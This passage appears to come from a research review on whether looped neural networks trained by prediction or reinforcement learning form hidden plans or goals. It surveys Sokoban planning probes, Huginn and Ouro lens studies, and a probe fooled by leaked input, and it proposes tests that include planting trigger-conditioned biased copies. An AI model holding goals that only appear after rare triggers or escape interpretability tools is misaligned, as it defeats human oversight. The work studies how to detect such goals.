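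Both papers are proposals, with no results from a trained Scientist AI. The long-term plan is to train one from scratch, because a network that starts as an ordinary language model may already have learned to imitate human drives. In the short term, the 2025 paper suggests building a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which gives up much of the protection of training from scratch.

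The 2026 paper describes a way to test the bound. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that they are rare. It would be weaker evidence if the search found none, because a predictor that is dangerous only when a rare trigger appears could go undetected.

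## What have experiments found inside networks that compute in loops?

Researchers have found detailed plans inside looped networks trained by reinforcement learning on a puzzle game. Inside looped language models, they have mostly found predictions that improve gradually from loop to loop. None of these studies looks for a goal in a looped model trained only to predict, so they are better evidence of what looped networks can represent than of what next-token training produces in them.

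### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning, without building in a planning procedure (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). The version whose internals later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It also carries its internal state from one move to the next, whereas Huginn by default doesn't carry its state from one token to the next.

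Guez and colleagues found that the network behaved in many ways like a planner and could make use of extra computing time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters. They report that six extra steps of processing the starting position raise the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate declines slightly beyond 16 steps.

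Extra thinking time could help even a network that has no plan, so two teams used probes to look for plans inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that received only the board did far worse, so the network, not the probes, had worked out the routes. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra loops, the routes became more accurate.

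To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's state to represent the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size produced the same behavior in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The evidence is weaker for the first layer, where the box intervention worked in 56.2% of cases and the random one in 31.5%.

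Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard difficult levels. They redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of attempts, or 82.5% if they counted a success whenever any alternative direction worked. Interventions on the player's walking direction succeeded only 7.1% of the time. The plan seems to be mainly about where the boxes go. It also reaches far ahead, since the box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

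### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the procedure in the network's weights. Of the 96 channels in the network's state, 59 store parts of the plan. Each of the simplest stands for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

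On each loop, the network lengthens its routes, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and deletes the last few squares, which lets an alternative take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network learned one rule for adding squares to a route and applies it repeatedly. Some writers expected looped networks to learn optimisation more easily because they can reuse a rule in this way. Although the network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, it used the same rule to solve a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4.

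Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues think it closely resembles a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating each and picking the best. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The later analysis of the weights brings the two views closer, because it shows that routes compete and that the network prunes bad ones. But the route with the strongest activation wins, and nobody has located a separate estimate of how well each plan would turn out.

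A forum post about the network, *pacing outside the box rnns learn to plan in sokoban*, calls it a "mesa-optimizer", the term that *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses for a learned system that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The experiments give much stronger evidence about the network's plans than about its objective. Taufeeque and colleagues hope the network will help others learn to identify a model's goal, which goes beyond reading its plans.

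### Pacing, and why the training matters

Of the behaviours found in these studies, the Sokoban network's circling comes closest to what porby's argument rules out. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers the score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, against 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more often, and the total time it spent stalling hardly changed.

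The network therefore gives up a little reward now for extra computation that earns more later. This is instrumental behaviour, and the network learned it through reinforcement learning. Finishing a level earns 10 points, and training passes credit for them back to earlier moves, including those that look useless. A network trained to predict the moves in recorded games would have no such incentive. It would probably still learn to work out routes, because knowing the route helps predict the moves, but it should pace only where the recorded players paced. Nobody in these studies trained such a network. Doing so would take few resources and would show which parts of the Sokoban result come from the loops and which from the reward.

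### What Huginn does with its loops

Huginn was trained by next-token prediction, so it is closer to the case in question. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for signs that it reasons step by step in its loops. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and read its state after each loop with two tools. The logit lens converts an intermediate state directly into token probabilities, as if the model had finished. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two output layers.

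In Huginn, the intermediate result, 6, and the final answer, 7, rose together in the first few loops, and the final answer was usually ahead. If Huginn worked through the sum in order, 6 should have become prominent first. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which the researchers don't explain. They also found that the readings depend heavily on the tool. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state.

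Huginn got only 19% of the sums right, and only 67 questions met the conditions for the analysis. But its scores on GSM8K support the same conclusion. Without written working, Huginn solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written working and 64 loops, it solved 24.9% under strict marking of the format and 38.1% under looser marking. The loops evidently can't yet replace written working in this model, so it seems unlikely to contain a long hidden plan. But this is only one weak model, and better training could change the result.

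A looped transformer can learn to take steps in order when the task requires it. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a chain of links through a permutation, a shuffled arrangement of items in which each item points to another. In one model with four layers and eight loops, probes could read the first link in the second loop, the second link in the third, the third link in the fourth, and the answer in the fifth. The same type of probe scored almost exactly at chance on an untrained model, so training had produced the sequence.

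### Refinement, recomputation and memory

The most thorough study of looped language models so far is Wang and Reid's *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). Their tool measures how a small change in an internal state affects a later state on average, and uses that relationship to translate the earlier state into words. They applied it to Ouro with four loops and to Huginn with 16.

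Researchers gave Ouro the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first loop, the readable concepts were boots and footwear. "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, appeared in the second loop and stayed. For an easier question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first after one loop. For 47 + 38, the answer settled only in the fourth loop, although "eighty" had appeared by the second. In ordinary text, the top prediction after three loops matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

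This looks like refinement, with harder questions taking longer. The closest thing to weighing alternatives appeared in a version of the riddle that asked about the currency before 2002. The tempting wrong answer "euro" peaked in Ouro's second loop and then declined, while "Italy" kept growing, and Ouro correctly answered lira. This one example is weak evidence for search, since refinement would also replace a worse guess with a better one.

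The two models keep their intermediate results in different ways. Ouro converts its results into something close to a next-token prediction at the end of every loop, and the next loop recomputes them. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing one concept with another partway through. When they made the replacement only in the second loop, the answer changed as intended in 21% of trials, because the later loops tended to restore the original concept. When they kept the replacement in place through loops two to four, the rate rose to 38%.

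Huginn seems to recompute its answer continually from the text, carrying very little over between loops. An answer computed by the second or third loop stays readable through all 16, but Wang and Reid showed that it depends on the encoded input, which Huginn receives again on every loop. They swapped that input for one from a prompt that differed by a single word, in some runs as late as the twelfth loop. The final answer switched to match the new prompt in all 30 configurations, and the old answer faded within about two loops.

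The experiment is evidence against a hidden plan lasting more than two loops in such a model only if the plan affects the answer. Wang and Reid point out that their lens is built from a state's influence on what the model is about to output, so it maps anything without that influence to roughly zero, even if it is present. In one test, they named a category and asked the model to think of a concept that wasn't in the prompt. In both models, the lens found no more sign of that concept than of comparable ones. It can't distinguish a model that isn't holding the concept from one that is holding it without using it. For the same reason, it couldn't detect a goal that leaves every training prediction unchanged.

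In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) measured how far a network's internal states moved, without translating them into words. In a looped model the size of GPT-2, each loop changed the state less than the one before, and most of the shrinking happened within five to ten loops. Late in training, successive changes were at an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees to each other, so the state followed a curve instead of a straight line. The researchers interpreted this as fine adjustment, with larger changes happening between the looped parts of the network.

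Their evidence is observational, and shrinking steps don't rule out search. The Sudoku networks in *Equilibrium Reasoners* also settle as they loop, and Huang and colleagues found that the ones that settle most completely are the most accurate. People often solve hard Sudoku grids by trying a digit and backtracking. A network could do something similar and still settle into a state that hardly changes.

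So the loops of today's language models mostly look like refinement, with much recomputation and no clear sign of search. Von Busch's student project on Huginn also fits this pattern, since its decoded answers shifted from wrong to right over the loops. But the tools are best at finding content that is becoming the next token, and that content would look like refinement in almost any competent predictor.

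### When the input already contains the answer

A probe can also succeed without revealing anything about the loops. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima describes a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters whose training included reinforcement learning on a deliberately flawed task. The input sometimes leaked information that the model could exploit to earn reward. The hope was that probes on the loops might warn of such behaviour, in place of the written reasoning that people can read in other models.

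The probes scored 1.0 at every loop on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes on the model before the reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes that read only the encoded input. A single bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes had detected the leak in the question, and the loops added nothing to that signal.

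Without those controls, the experiment would have looked like a complete success. Fatima therefore wants every probing study of a recurrent model's loops to include a test on the input alone. The Sokoban result passes that test, because Bush and colleagues' probes did far better on the network's state than on the board. *Inside the Loop* uses an untrained model as a control. A claim to have found a goal in a looped predictor would need controls at least as strong, since text about somebody with a goal contains plenty of evidence of that goal before the model computes anything. For example, a probe that detected ambition while a predictor read *Macbeth* could be detecting the ambition of the character described in the text.

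The result comes from one very small model and one kind of flaw, which was recognizable from the input. Probing loops may still be useful in other cases, and Fatima lists kinds of exploit for which the loops should add information.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train two predictors on the same human-written text, one with a fixed depth and one with loops, and compare how they behave once they predict equally well. If unlimited computation leads to goals, the looped model should show systematic biases that the fixed-depth model lacks.

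**Matching the models** takes more than giving them equal computation. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), ordinary models beat looped ones by about 0.10 nats per token at equal computation. That gap is five times the loss added by turning every 50/50 prediction into 60/40, so differences in skill could easily hide a small bias. Schwethelm and colleagues' results suggest pairing the looped model with a somewhat larger ordinary one instead, so that the two reach about the same loss.

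Even then, models with the same average loss can have different strengths. The ordinary model has more parameters and will probably store more facts, while the looped one may be better at reasoning. Researchers should therefore compare the two on kinds of text where their losses also match.

You et al. use a tidier method, adding loops to a copy of an existing model and giving both versions the same further training. This removes many accidental differences between the two. But they trained on answers written by another language model, so their models learned to imitate an assistant. Both versions would also inherit whatever the original had already learned. Their method would make a good pilot study, but the main comparison needs models trained from scratch.

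The next experiment could measure **bias in the outputs** with porby's test, which scores the endings a model writes for signs of a possible goal. If the score is a yes-or-no property that half of all endings have, then with about 20,000 endings from each model, a difference of one percentage point would be twice its standard error. The looped model should also complete the texts at several loop counts. A bias that grows steadily with the number of loops would be much more interesting than a constant one, because the weights and training data are the same at every count.

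On texts unlike the training data, porby expects a predictor's behaviour to become chaotic, while a hidden agent should push in the same direction wherever it can. A test could therefore check whether the shifts in behaviour across many kinds of unusual text favour the same goal. With 40 unrelated kinds of text and one goal chosen in advance, random shifts would favour that goal in 30 or more of them only about one time in a thousand. Damaged models also share habits, such as repeating themselves, so a third model with random noise added to its weights would be a useful comparison.

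**Running past the training depth** has a separate pitfall, which *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) demonstrates. It compares three models that all pass each token through 24 layers in training, but with different numbers of stored layers and loops. The table shows their scores on one task when they run past that depth.

| Stored layers and loops in training | Score after 32 loops | Score at eight times the training loops |
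|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 4 loops | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 0.838 | 0.918 |
| 24 layers, 1 loop | 0.490 | 0.828 |

When models are compared after 32 loops, training with loops seems to make them far more robust. But 32 loops is eight times the training depth of a model trained with four loops, and 32 times that of a model trained with one. When each model runs for eight times its own training depth, the differences are no longer statistically detectable. Comparing models at the same number of loops can also mislead researchers looking for goals, since a model run further past its training depth will behave more strangely for that reason alone. Researchers can use an ordinary model as a control by sending a token through its whole stack of layers several times too.

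Researchers should judge whether the looped model has settled by its predictions, not its internal state. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* found that one can settle without the other unless training varies the number of loops. It would also be worth adding a looped model trained with a penalty for using more loops, to see whether the penalty removes any bias that the other models show.

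Each of these tests means little until someone has shown that it can find a goal that is really there. Researchers could check this by training one copy of the looped model to favour some outcome by one percentage point wherever the text allows it, and another copy to do so only after a rare phrase or beyond a certain number of loops. People who don't know which copy is which would then run all the tests. If they caught the first copy and missed the second, finding no goal in the original model would be evidence against a steady bias, but very little evidence against one that appears only under certain conditions.
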